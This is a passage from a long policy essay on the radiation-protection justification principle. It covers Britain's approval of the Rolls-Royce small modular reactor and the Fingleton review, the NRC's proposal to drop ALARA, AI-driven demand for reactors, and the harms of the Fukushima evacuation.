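The 10 mSv figure works well enough as an upper limit, though. If 500 workers each received the full 10 mSv every year, their collective dose would be 5 person-sieverts a year, or about 0.29 weighted cases. At the $5 million a case used in earlier examples, that is worth about $1.4 million a year. A 470-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the detriment to workers would come to about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even a large error in the dose would hardly affect the balance. Regulators also measure discharges from nuclear sites and publish the results every year, so they would find out if the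 assumption was wrong.

Accidents are harder to bound in this way, because a severe accident is one in which the protections have failed. The UK government took its estimate of the cost of such an accident, tens of billions of pounds, from a 2017 study, which attributed the cost mainly to evacuation, long-term relocation and lost farm production. The government conceded that "the precise radiological impact of an accident cannot be fully quantified" because there are too many variables. It then relied on the regulators and on the reactor's safety features, such as control rods that drop into the core by gravity if the power fails. It gave no probability for a severe accident.

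A rough probability would have been enough, and would probably have helped the government's case. If an accident costs £50 billion and happens once in 10,000 years of operation, which would be a poor record for a modern design, the expected cost is £5 million a year, or about 0.14p per kilowatt-hour. If it happens once in a million years, the expected cost is £50,000 a year. These figures leave out much that matters to people who lose their homes, and they don't show who would pay. British law makes the operator liable for damage without proof of fault, but Fingleton notes that international conventions cap that liability. The public would probably bear much of the cost of an accident on this scale.

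The standards that the government relied on were also about to change. It assured readers that the reactor would have to meet the numerical targets for accidents in ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which the government published the same day, announced a review of those principles as part of a programme to make nuclear regulation less cautious. The programme would also give ONR a legal objective to further the government's goals on growth, climate and national security. The government insisted that this was not deregulation, and it left the legal dose limits and the linear no-threshold model unchanged. The new targets may be just as safe and cheaper to meet. But a minister who justifies a reactor by pointing to later regulation needs to know what that regulation will require, and nobody knew that in March 2026.

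The treatment of spent fuel has a similar weakness. Britain intends to bury its most dangerous waste in a deep repository but has not yet chosen a site. The government conceded that it could not assess in detail what the Rolls-Royce reactor's fuel would add, yet stated that the fuel "will be safely disposed of" there, because any repository would have to be safe to get permission. This argument supports the safety of a repository but does not show that Britain will ever have one. In August 2025, according to Fingleton, the government's infrastructure body gave the repository project its worst rating, which means that successful delivery appears unachievable. Surface storage can be safe for several decades, so the delay need not harm anyone soon, but storing the fuel for much longer has different costs from burying it.

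### The missing price

Since the expected harm from radiation is so small, the balance depends mostly on whether the electricity is worth more than it costs to produce. The government could not say what the electricity would cost. It still concluded that the reactor's social and economic benefits outweighed the public funding the reactor would need, without giving a total for either.

In the Lords, the opposition speaker Lord Roborough asked how the price would compare with that of other sources. The minister replied that officials had assessed the economic aspects and found that the benefits outweighed the detriments, but added that "cost effectiveness is not determined through the process we are looking at today" and that other decisions on energy policy and investment would deal with it. In the MOX case, the Court of Appeal had held that a government cannot ignore capital costs when it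 considers unbuilt plants. The Rolls-Royce decision discussed costs but gave no figures, so its discussion cannot show that the benefits are larger.

Lord Roborough also asked which value of carbon the government had used. He contrasted its internal figure of £273 a tonne with a price of £60 in the British emissions trading scheme, and the minister left the question for another occasion. If the reactor replaces a gas power station that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the avoided emissions are worth about 11p per kilowatt-hour at the higher value and 2.4p at the lower one. The difference is about 60 times the pessimistic estimate of accident costs above. If the reactor replaces wind or solar power instead, it avoids almost no emissions, because by the government's own account their lifetime emissions are similar to those of nuclear power. Its advantage would then be that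 it runs when the wind doesn't blow, which would have to be valued separately.

The government compared the reactor with some alternatives but did not rank them. It found that nuclear power has much lower emissions than gas with carbon capture, which can also supply electricity on demand. The Rolls-Royce design came out slightly worse on several counts than the large reactors that Britain had already justified. It is likely to cause somewhat higher life-cycle emissions and to produce more high-level waste per unit of energy. Under ICRP's 1983 rule, the government would have had to show what the smaller reactor offers in return, such as faster construction. ICRP's current test requires only a positive balance, so these drawbacks did not count against it. Lady Grender, who supported the regulations in the Lords, worried that nuclear projects would draw money and attention away from renewable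 power and storage. The minister answered that renewables remained an absolute priority and that the country needed a mix of energy sources.

The government also treated the reactor as both new and familiar. About a fifth of respondents thought it belonged to an existing class, since Britain already has a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell B. Defra disagreed because the country has no small modular reactors and the design differs from that of the large ones. But it relied heavily on decades of experience with those large reactors when it assessed reliability, fuel and waste. Much of that experience applies to the new design, but it doesn't cover factory production of a smaller plant, which is supposed to make the reactor quicker to build and which nobody has tested in Britain.

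### What an early decision can do

Ministers had a reasonable defence for most of these gaps. In the Lords, the minister called the approval "a generic, non-site-specific decision" that does not authorise the construction or operation of any reactor. A developer still needs a site licence from ONR, environmental permits and planning consent. Settling the cooling system or assessing the effect on a local estuary would be wasteful before anyone has chosen a site, and nobody can calculate exact doses until the engineers finish the design. If the developer wants a subsidy, another minister must approve a value-for-money assessment. Without a subsidy, private investors bear the risk that the electricity costs too much, so they have a strong reason to check the project's economics themselves.

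Waiting for better evidence on costs would also repeat the sunk-cost problem of the MOX plant, because that evidence comes from detailed design and construction contracts. It would be unfair to demand figures in 2026 that a developer could not supply until 2032.

But an early decision can use ranges where exact figures are missing. Defra could have calculated the highest electricity price at which the reactor would still do more good than harm, given a stated value for carbon and for reliable supply. Later decision makers could then have compared the actual price with that figure. Defra could also have stated how likely an accident would have to be before the balance changed. Neither calculation requires a site or a finished design.

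Without such figures, it is unclear who will make the whole comparison. ONR will judge safety, the environment agencies discharges, and the energy department subsidies. The planning process weighs benefits against local harm, but under a national policy that already treats nuclear power as needed. Justification is the only stage designed to weigh all the benefits and harms together, and in this case it left the most important ones to the other stages.

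### The proposal to drop the separate test

The Nuclear Regulatory Review appeared on 24 November 2025, while the Rolls-Royce consultation was still open. The prime minister had asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. The taskforce concluded that the separate justification process for new light water reactors, which include all pressurised water reactors, should be abolished.

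The first part of Recommendation 35 proposes legislation under which a nuclear installation would automatically count as justified once it had obtained any one of planning permission, a nuclear site licence or a pass at Stage 2 of the Generic Design Assessment. In that assessment, ONR and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The second part is that the environment secretary should determine, under Regulation 12 of the 2004 regulations, that generating electricity from low-enriched uranium oxide fuel in light water reactors is justified. If she did not do so by the target date of December 2027, Parliament should achieve the same result by primary legislation.

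Fingleton argued mainly that the process duplicates later work. He said it adds as much as two years of work with no apparent benefit, because regulators later examine the same issues in more detail. One developer had to supply cooling-water information that belonged to a later stage. Each application costs Defra about £750,000 and may cost the developer the same amount again. He wrote that the resulting decisions are often high-level summaries of the benefits of nuclear power with "boilerplate text about the law and reactor designs". Most of those who gave evidence thought other rules already covered every aspect of health that the process protected.

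He also found the treatment of reactors inconsistent. The maker of a new CT scanner has to meet technical standards but does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. The barrister Stephen Tromans had advised that the law did not require a separate decision for each reactor design either. Most countries with nuclear power, including the United States, Canada, France and Japan, have no separate justification process and treat a design as justified if it meets their licensing and environmental standards.

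The Rolls-Royce case supports much of this. Much of the decision would have read the same for any pressurised water reactor, and it postponed so many questions that it is hard to name a design it would have stopped. The argument about cost and delay is weaker. The £1.5 million bill is tiny for a technology whose first project will cost billions, and the two-year process did not necessarily delay the project by two years, since the government chose the bidder and the site while the application was pending.

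Duplication is a good reason to remove a check only if the remaining checks cover the same question. Fingleton thought it implausible that a project could obtain planning permission and a site licence and then fail a justification test. That may be right, but the proposed law would require only one of three approvals: planning permission, a site licence or a design assessment. The last two concern safety, security and the environment, and neither requires anyone to decide whether the electricity is worth having at the price. A reactor could therefore become justified in law without anyone having weighed its benefits. The judge in the THORP case had refused to let ministers treat justification as irrelevant in much the same way.

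The proposal for a single decision on all light water reactors is easier to defend. ICRP applies justification to types of practice, and the main benefit, reliable electricity with low emissions, hardly varies between these designs. One careful assessment for the whole class could be much better than a series of thin ones. But Fingleton thought that application documents from 2009 were an adequate basis for it, though they predate the Fukushima accident and most of the country's recent experience of building reactors. His own review describes Britain as the most expensive country in the world for nuclear projects. ICRP allows a justification to be reviewed when new information appears, and evidence that a practice costs far more than expected surely qualifies.

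### The government's response

Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the Future* reports that the prime minister accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations within days of the review. The government published its detailed response on 13 March 2026, the same day Defra published the Rolls-Royce decision. It agreed with the review's intent on justification but preferred a different route. Great British Energy – Nuclear would apply to Defra within six months for a Regulation 12 determination covering all light water reactors. The government would then use that experience to simplify the process for other reactor types, and would consider changing the law only if this proved impossible. It therefore set aside, for now, the idea that a licence or a design assessment could replace justification.

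This route at least still requires an application and a minister's decision on it. But a state-owned company with its own reactor programme will make the case for the whole class, and another part of the same government will judge it. According to New Energy World, the government noted that the Rolls-Royce reactor might be the last light water design to go through the process individually. If so, the class decision will be the last time anyone has to justify this kind of reactor, which makes it more important that the assessment includes a price.

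Legislation was moving more slowly. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out the review's recommendations, but in late July a barristers' briefing, 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), still described the bill as one the government intended to introduce. Ministers expect to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027. At the end of September 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

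## Radiation rules in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and most radioactive materials. Its basic radiation rules are in Part 20 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They limit doses to 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public, and they require licence holders to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) below those limits. Part 20 doesn't require anyone to show first that an activity does more good than harm. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the ALARA requirement.

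### Where the benefit comes in

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains that it applies the justification principle. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, its proposed rule of July 2026, states that justification "is satisfied by the NRC's enacting legislation, NRC regulations, and the licensing process". On this view, Congress decided that nuclear power was justified when it opened it to private companies in 1954, and any activity that gets a licence serves the general welfare.

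ICRP expects governments to make this kind of judgement, so a legislature is a suitable body for it. But Congress judged the technology as a whole more than seventy years ago. An applicant for a reactor licence today mainly has to prove that the reactor is safe. Fingleton's proposal to treat a British reactor as justified once it has a site licence would have much the same effect.

Under the definition of ALARA in Part 20, licence holders must keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, "consistent with the purpose for which the licensed activity is undertaken". The definition doesn't require them to justify the activity itself.

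For a new reactor, the environmental review comes closest to a justification test. The NRC's environmental rules have long required it to weigh a reactor's benefits against its costs and to consider reasonable alternatives before granting a licence. The requirement to consider alternatives goes further than ICRP. The NRC is rewriting these rules too. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), from a group that favours new reactors, lists 8 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rules.

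The NRC considers usefulness most directly when a company wants to sell a radioactive product to people without a licence. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted a policy in 1965 of basing approval on both the exposure from a product and its apparent usefulness. The commission doubted that toys, novelties and adornments offered more than a marginal benefit. In line with this policy, NRC regulations still let people own certain self-luminous products, such as gun sights lit by tritium, without a licence, but not toys, adornments or products with a mainly frivolous purpose.

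Under the 1965 policy, the commission would generally accept the risk if users were unlikely to receive more than a few hundredths of the recommended dose limits. It would weigh the benefits closely only above that level. A low dose could therefore largely make up for a doubtful benefit, which the IAEA's guide does not allow.

### The order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. Under a system based only on such limits, a regulator would check only that doses stayed below them. Two months later, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, argued for ending ALARA and raising the dose limits for both workers and the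 public, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

The NRC rejected the more radical options and kept the linear model and the general limits. It found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative to the linear model ready for regulatory use. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. That is a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers, so the NRC could not treat every dose below the limit as harmless.

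The NRC proposed to delete ALARA, although ALARA follows from the linear model. The NRC objects to how people apply it. It argues that licence holders feel obliged to make any dose reduction they can, not just reasonable ones, and that inspectors may enforce the rule inconsistently. Many companies spend much more to avoid a given dose than the NRC's guidance would justify. In 2021, the NRC refused three petitions to abandon the linear model and drop ALARA. It explained then that ALARA required only reasonable measures, and it still considers that description correct.

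### The graded approach

Licence holders would follow a "graded approach to dose management" instead of ALARA, taking stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. The table gives the main steps. The steps for workers mostly restate existing rules, and the steps for the public would appear in guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

| Expected dose in a year | Action |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | Train the worker in radiation safety |
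| Worker, above 5 mSv | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Worker, above 50 mSv | Use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
| Member of the public, below 0.25 mSv | No analysis of further reductions |
| Member of the public, 0.25 mSv or more | Compare the cost of further reductions with the dose they would avoid |

For the cost comparison, the NRC suggests $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, or $520,000 per person-sievert. A company could decline any measure that cost more than this for the dose it avoided. The same test would be acceptable for workers. Part of optimisation would therefore remain as a calculation with a clear stopping point, which is an improvement on an undefined duty to be reasonable.

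But the graded approach would change the purpose of the precautions. ALARA requires lower doses because they mean less risk, while the graded approach is meant to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes that reducing public doses below the limit "in and of itself is not necessary for ensuring the public health and safety".

The rule had apparently not been finalized by early December 2026. Public comments closed on 31 August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance had listed the final rule for 23 November, but by September the date had moved to 17 February 2027.

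McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The decision may also affect commercial reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC completed a rule in October that lets companies support a licence application with test data from the department's demonstration reactors. Companies must still meet the NRC's own requirements.

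### What a limit permits on its own

Suppose a factory has a radioactive source, and shielding that costs $10,000 a year to maintain keeps the dose to each of 1,000 neighbours at 0.05 mSv a year. Without the shielding, each would receive 0.9 mSv. That is still below the 1 mSv limit, so a system of limits alone would let the owner remove the shielding. Removing it would save the owner $10,000 a year but raise the neighbours' collective dose by 0.85 person-sieverts a year, which is $442,000 of harm at the NRC's price.

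ALARA would require the owner to keep the shielding. The graded approach probably would too, since 0.9 mSv is high enough to call for a cost comparison. But if removing the shielding raised the dose only to 0.2 mSv, the guidance would call for no analysis. The owner could then remove it, unless another rule prevented this, even though the added harm would be valued at $78,000 a year, almost eight times the saving.

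None of these rules depends on what the factory makes. If its product were worthless, only a justification test would give the regulator a reason to refuse it.

### Wider exceptions to the limits

The NRC emphasises that the general limits would stay the same, but it also proposes to make them easier to exceed.

| Rule | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's annual limit | 50 mSv, or up to 100 in exceptional circumstances | 50 mSv, or up to 100 if the total over five years stays within 250 |
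| Public annual limit | 1 mSv, or up to 5 with NRC approval | 1 mSv, with no fixed ceiling on what the NRC may approve |
| Constraint on radioactive emissions to air | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.25 mSv a year |
| Adult caring for a patient in hospital | 5 mSv, or typically 20 with an exemption | 20 mSv without an exemption |

Nobody has used the existing exception for workers since it began in 1991, and the NRC thinks the paperwork deters employers. The new version would let an employer draw on dose that a worker was allowed in the previous four years but did not receive. Under the linear model, a worker who receives 250 mSv over five years has about the same cancer risk whether or not the dose is spread evenly. But most workers receive far less than that, and the proposal would let their employers later use dose that counts as avoided harm under ALARA. It would exclude minors and workers who have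 declared a pregnancy.

For the public, the NRC would judge each request for a higher limit separately, and it expects to approve mainly those where the higher limit would be brief or affect few people. It considers the risk at the ordinary limit very low. By its estimate, 70 years at 1 mSv a year would add 0.35 percentage points, or about 1 in 290, to a person's 20% lifetime risk of dying from cancer. Comparing the added risk with the risk people already face makes it look small, but doesn't show what people living near a plant get in return.

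The proposal does weigh benefit against risk for people who care for patients treated with radioactive drugs. It justifies the higher dose on the grounds that caregivers' company may be essential to the patient's wellbeing and that they knowingly consent. The hospital would have to record the reason for each caregiver's dose and keep the record for three years.

### Whether doses will rise

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the proposal does not lower safety standards. "We're just removing the ambiguity," he said. He expects little change at existing large reactors, but thinks clearer rules would help companies designing small ones. The NRC also argues that employers will keep doses well below the limits without ALARA, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that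 companies would not "let everything run up to the limits".

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the higher emissions standard could let permitted doses rise even though the limit was unchanged. He preferred improving ALARA to abolishing it, and noted that it already allows trade-offs between dose and cost. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to keep the principle and define "reasonable", though she was open to being persuaded.

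ALARA can do harm when people apply it badly. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress that is more dangerous than the radiation. But this example supports counting all the risks, as optimisation is supposed to do.

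The NRC's own document partly supports the critics. In it, the NRC acknowledges that, because of precautions "generally founded on ALARA practices", workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit. The NRC had earlier declined to adopt ICRP's stricter worker limit, an average of 20 mSv a year, partly because actual doses were already lower. If ALARA kept doses low, removing it weakens the case for leaving the limit at 50 mSv. Higley similarly suggested that the United States may need to adopt the international limit if it gives up ALARA.

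Market incentives will probably prevent a general rise in doses to the limits, but they protect workers better than the public. An employer pays for delays when workers enter high-radiation areas. It pays much less when a neighbour's dose rises from 0.05 to 0.2 mSv, so the public is more vulnerable to a gradual increase than the industry's assurances suggest.

ICRP's first principle covers any decision that alters exposure, including a change in the rules. The NRC estimates that its proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At $520,000 per person-sievert, an extra collective dose of 20 person-sieverts a year, or 1 mSv each for 20,000 people, would cancel that saving. If the $520,000 were adjusted for inflation, a somewhat smaller dose would be enough. The NRC's summary of costs and benefits includes no figure for extra dose. It also omits benefits that the agency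 could not quantify, and faster reactor construction might be worth far more than $10.5 million.

### Reactors built for AI

The NRC names competition in artificial intelligence among its reasons for urgent action. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to this reason in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that using nuclear energy to develop generative AI increases the public's risk of exposure "without a clear or substantiated benefit to justify it". They accept that nuclear power could help to cut carbon emissions, but they worry that AI companies would take the electricity for themselves while the public bore the risk.

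Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that the reactors can be ready in time. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They count five small modular reactor designs in operation and 62 still at the design stage. If the reactors cannot meet the deadline, it is a poor reason to weaken the rules. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will build their reactors, because pressure for speed may compromise safety.

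Supporters of faster construction reply that excessive caution also harms people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argues that unbalanced use of ALARA, by holding back nuclear energy, may do society more harm than the low doses it prevents. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told McDermott that ALARA had given regulators a "moving target" and that they could make more rational decisions without it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expects many of the NRC's proposed rules to make licensing more efficient, but wants safeguards for public health and the environment.

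The supporters have a strong case about normal operation. Even the pessimistic estimate for the Rolls-Royce reactor put the harm to workers at about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity of modest value would outweigh it. If an AI company pays the full cost of a reactor, that is some evidence that the electricity is worth having, and no one requires an aluminium smelter to justify its use of power. If the alternative is a gas plant, the reactor also avoids carbon emissions.

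But the price shows only what the electricity is worth to the company. A clean, well-run reactor can still power an AI system that does more harm than good to everyone else. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection therefore depends largely on whether the AI is justified, which the NRC's licensing process isn't designed to decide. The NRC has nonetheless used the race to develop AI as a reason to relax radiation protection, without estimating what the public would gain from it.

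## The evacuation after the Fukushima accident

The NRC argues that too much caution about radiation can harm people, and the Fukushima evacuation is the strongest evidence for this. In March 2011, more than 100,000 people left their homes around the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the evacuation hastened the deaths of many of the frailest. Under the justification principle, any decision that alters exposure has to do more good than harm, including a decision to evacuate people or clean up their land. In emergency guidance published two years before the accident, ICRP had asked for the whole package of protective measures to pass this test.

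### Who left and what dose they avoided

The earthquake and tsunami struck on 11 March. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. On 22 April it extended the order to places further out where residents might receive 20 mSv or more in a year, and gave them a month to leave. *Measurement of Individual Doses of Radiation by Personal Dosimeter Is Important* reports that about 154,000 people evacuated, 109,000 from the area under evacuation orders and 45,000 without an order.

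Evacuees received low doses. According to slides by the French atomic energy commission, CEA (2021), the United Nations radiation committee (UNSCEAR) estimated average first-year doses of 0.2 to 8 mSv for infants from the evacuated municipalities, and about 70% of that for adults. But these figures can't show that the evacuation was unnecessary, because leaving helped keep the doses low.

The dose avoided is a better measure of the benefit. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group critical of nuclear power, reports that UNSCEAR estimated the avoided dose at no more than 40 mSv for adults, and no more than 500 milligrays to the thyroid. At ICRP's 5.7% per sievert, 40 mSv adds about 0.23 percentage points to a person's risk, or 1 in 440. Most people avoided less than that. The thyroid dose matters most for small children, whose thyroids are especially sensitive to radiation.

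UNSCEAR's chair said in a press release from the UN Information Service (2021) that nobody had documented any harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation. The committee thought any future cancers from the radiation were unlikely to be discernible, although a real effect can be too small to detect.

### Hospital patients and care-home residents

The evacuation did immediate harm to hospital patients. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 died during it or soon after, of causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia. Nobody had planned for a release of radioactive material on this scale, and staff had hurried the patients onto buses, which interrupted their medical care. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, count 43 patients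 from three hospitals who died immediately after the evacuation and 17 more who died within three months.

Some of these patients would have died anyway, so the number of deaths alone doesn't show how many the evacuation caused. Care homes allow a better comparison. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, studied three homes in Minamisoma, between 20 and 30 km from the plant. The government had told people there to stay indoors, but all the homes in the area chose to evacuate within two weeks because of fears about radiation and a shortage of medicines. After the disaster, the residents' death rate rose to about eight times its previous level, compared with about two and a half times in two homes in neighbouring Soma that did not evacuate.

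Murakami and colleagues converted these deaths into days of life expectancy lost, so they could compare them with cancers that might appear decades later. They compared the actual departure on 22 March with a slower one on 20 June, by which time other local hospitals were admitting patients again. Staying those 90 days would have exposed residents to an extra 0.4 mSv and staff to an extra 0.6 mSv.

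| Days of life expectancy lost, group total | 191 residents | 184 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after the actual evacuation | 11,000 | Not measured |
| Radiation from staying 90 more days | 1.7 | 26 |
| Radiation if everyone received 20 mSv | 100 | 1,000 |
| Radiation if everyone received 100 mSv | 530 | 5,300 |

Judging by the homes in Soma, the shock of the disaster itself accounts for about 880 of the 11,000 days lost. The remaining loss is about 53 days per resident. Leaving early saved the average resident 13 minutes of life expectancy and the average member of staff about three and a half hours. The staff therefore received more than 90% of the benefit, although the deaths were among the residents.

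The result does not depend on the low doses that people in Minamisoma turned out to receive. An evacuation this deadly would have prevented as much harm as it caused only if it had spared each person in the homes about 170 mSv. Considering only the residents, even a dose of 100 mSv would have done about a twentieth of the harm that the evacuation did.

But the comparison with Soma probably overstates the harm done by the evacuation. The Minamisoma homes were running short of supplies, and some residents might have died if they had stayed. Murakami and colleagues also had no estimate of deaths in a slower evacuation. Matsumoto and colleagues point out that damaged buildings and a lack of staff can force a hospital to close, whatever the radiation level.

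Much of the harm was probably avoidable. The death rate did not correlate significantly with how far residents travelled or how many times they moved. Murakami and colleagues attached more importance to poor care during the journey, unprepared destinations, and new staff who didn't know the residents.

### The official count

Japan's official figures are much higher. The Reconstruction Agency's national count, *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 2,350 disaster-related deaths that local authorities in Fukushima Prefecture had recognised by the end of 2025. About 90% of the dead were over 65. The 2,350 deaths are more than half of the 4,181 that Fukushima Prefecture (2026) attributes to the disaster, including the earthquake and tsunami.

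"Disaster-related death" is a legal category that determines whether a family receives a condolence grant. Matsumoto and colleagues explain that it covers people whose injury or illness became fatal because of the physical toll of evacuation. The family has to apply, and a local committee decides, sometimes without a medical evaluation. The committees have no uniform standard. Some families never apply, so the official figure may be too low.

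Fukushima's total also includes deaths unrelated to the nuclear accident, because the tsunami drove people from their homes too. The tsunami also devastated Miyagi and Iwate prefectures, which have recognised 932 and 472 such deaths. Fukushima's much higher total suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused a large share of the deaths there, but the exact number is unknown.

A rough calculation compares the deaths with the radiation avoided. If all 109,000 people under evacuation orders had avoided the maximum of 40 mSv, the linear no-threshold model implies about 250 fewer weighted cases of cancer and heritable disease. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, estimates that a radiation cancer takes an average of 20 years of life. If every case were a fatal cancer, the evacuation would have saved at most about 5,000 years of life. If it caused all 2,350 deaths, it did more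 harm than good if the victims lost an average of more than about two years each. If it caused half of them, the threshold is a little over four years. People who stayed away for longer avoided some further dose, but most initially avoided far less than 40 mSv, so the true balance is probably worse for the evacuation than these figures suggest.

This total reflects the effects of several decisions. In Minamisoma, more than 30% of the disaster-related deaths came more than six months after the earthquake, so the first rushed journeys cannot explain all of them. Leaving in the first days, staying away for years and cleaning up the land each have a different balance of benefit and harm.

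### Leaving in the first days

The strongest defence of the urgent evacuation is that nobody knew how bad the accident would become. Explosions damaged three reactor buildings between 12 and 15 March, and the main release came on the 15th, three days after the 20 km order. On 17 March, *Are Japan's Efforts in Vain?* (Acton, 2011) reported that the United States was moving its citizens and that Japan might be unable to feed or shelter more evacuees if the danger zone grew. It would be unfair to judge officials by dose estimates that took years to produce.

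The radiation was also dangerous. At the symposium that Matsumoto and colleagues describe, a researcher from Japan's atomic energy agency presented simulations of several accidents. A release like the one from Fukushima's second reactor could give people within 30 km more than 100 mSv in a week. Staying indoors for two days would cut that week's dose by about 60%, or by about 40% in accidents that release mainly radioactive gases such as xenon. Sheltering can therefore partly replace evacuation, provided people have food, medicine and someone to look after them.

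For a healthy family near the plant, a few nights away carry little risk, so even a small chance of a large dose is a good reason to leave. Delay can increase their dose. *The Fukushima Health Management Survey* found that the highest external dose in the first four months was 25 mSv, and that doses above 15 mSv occurred mainly among people who left late.

The same evacuation order can be wrong for a hospital patient. In one group of evacuated patients, 48% had died by the end of 2011, and those who depended on drips or injections died at about six times the rate of the others. Such patients should usually wait until an ambulance and a bed are ready. But they can wait only if staff stay with them, and the staff are younger and have more to lose from radiation. In Minamisoma the extra dose to staff would have been tiny, though they couldn't have known that in March 2011. Asking for volunteers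 and measuring their doses would have been fairer than ordering staff to stay or moving everyone at once.

### Staying away for years

Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for relocation, meaning a long-term or permanent move, than for the initial evacuation. By late April 2011 the government could measure the contamination and had time to consider what moving would do to people.

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, examined relocation with a method that Thomas developed. Thomas describes the steps in the University of Bristol's *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time*. The researchers first estimate how much life expectancy a measure saves by preventing radiation cancers. They then estimate the most that people would pay for this gain, based on national income per head and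 people's aversion to risk, which is inferred from how they divide their time between work and leisure. The J-value is the actual cost divided by this maximum, so a measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much. If people would pay at most $30,000 each for a gain and relocation costs $150,000 per person, the J-value is 5.

Waddington and colleagues found no support for relocating the 160,000 people who moved long term after Fukushima. Thomas writes that the average loss of life expectancy would have been less than three months if nobody had left. He puts the loss from London's air pollution, for which nobody proposes an evacuation, at 4.5 months for the average resident.

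The method supports some relocations. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people in the first year and 220,000 more from 1990. Thomas calculated that moving was worthwhile for people who would otherwise have lost nine months or more of life expectancy, which was true of only 31,000. A more cautious rule, under which a whole settlement moves if one inhabitant in 20 would lose that much, raises the number to 72,500, all of them among the people moved in the first year.

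An average over the whole population can hide large differences, though. Murakami and colleagues estimate that 20 mSv shortens life expectancy by about nine days for a 20-year-old woman and a day and a half for a 60-year-old man. A young family may have good reason to leave a town where the grandparents should stay. The J-value also assumes that people pay their own share of the cost, whereas the power company or the government pays. It can show that relocation is a poor use of society's money, but a resident who turns down a free move gives up a small gain in safety and gets none of the savings.

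The calculation leaves out harms other than death. Some people who stay will live in fear of radiation, and those who leave may lose their work, neighbours and home. In Kahoku Shimpo's *不調のリスク 将来も* (2026), a psychiatrist who treats survivors describes a 2019 survey of about 500 people from Tsushima, a district that is still largely closed. Nearly half were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, a much higher share than after other Japanese disasters. The psychiatrist links this to how often they had to move. Counting such harms would probably weaken the case for long relocation further.

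Callen and McKenna, in *Saving Lives and Preventing Injuries from Unjustified Protective Actions*, trace the problem to the 20 mSv criterion. It came from the bottom of ICRP's 20 to 100 mSv range for emergencies, which ICRP had set without considering the harm from relocation. They calculate that a criterion of 100 mSv would have required no relocation beyond 30 km. They consider doses below 100 mSv too small to have a meaningful effect on health, but on the linear model 100 mSv to each of 10,000 people means 57 weighted cases, which is too many to ignore even if relocating everyone would do more harm. A criterion has to compare the harm from radiation with the harm from relocation, so it cannot be based on dose alone.

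The balance also changes with time. Roughly half of the radioactive caesium released was caesium-134, which loses half its radioactivity every two years, so each additional year away avoids a smaller dose. The harm from lost jobs and broken communities doesn't shrink at the same rate. A relocation that was justified in 2011 could have become unjustified a few years later, even with no new discovery about radiation.

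In April 2013, the government reclassified the evacuated areas by yearly dose and marked some as ready to reopen. Even so, about 85,000 of the 111,000 people it had moved were still away four and a half years after the accident, according to a University of Bristol press release. Tamura City's *福島県の復興状況について* (2026), a briefing on the prefecture's recovery, gives 22,625 remaining evacuees in May 2026, down from a peak of 164,865. Evacuation orders still apply in parts of seven municipalities.

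### Cleaning up to low doses

Decontamination, such as stripping topsoil and washing buildings, lets people live at home, and Thomas prefers it to relocation. However, its benefit shrinks as the dose falls, while the cost of the work may not.

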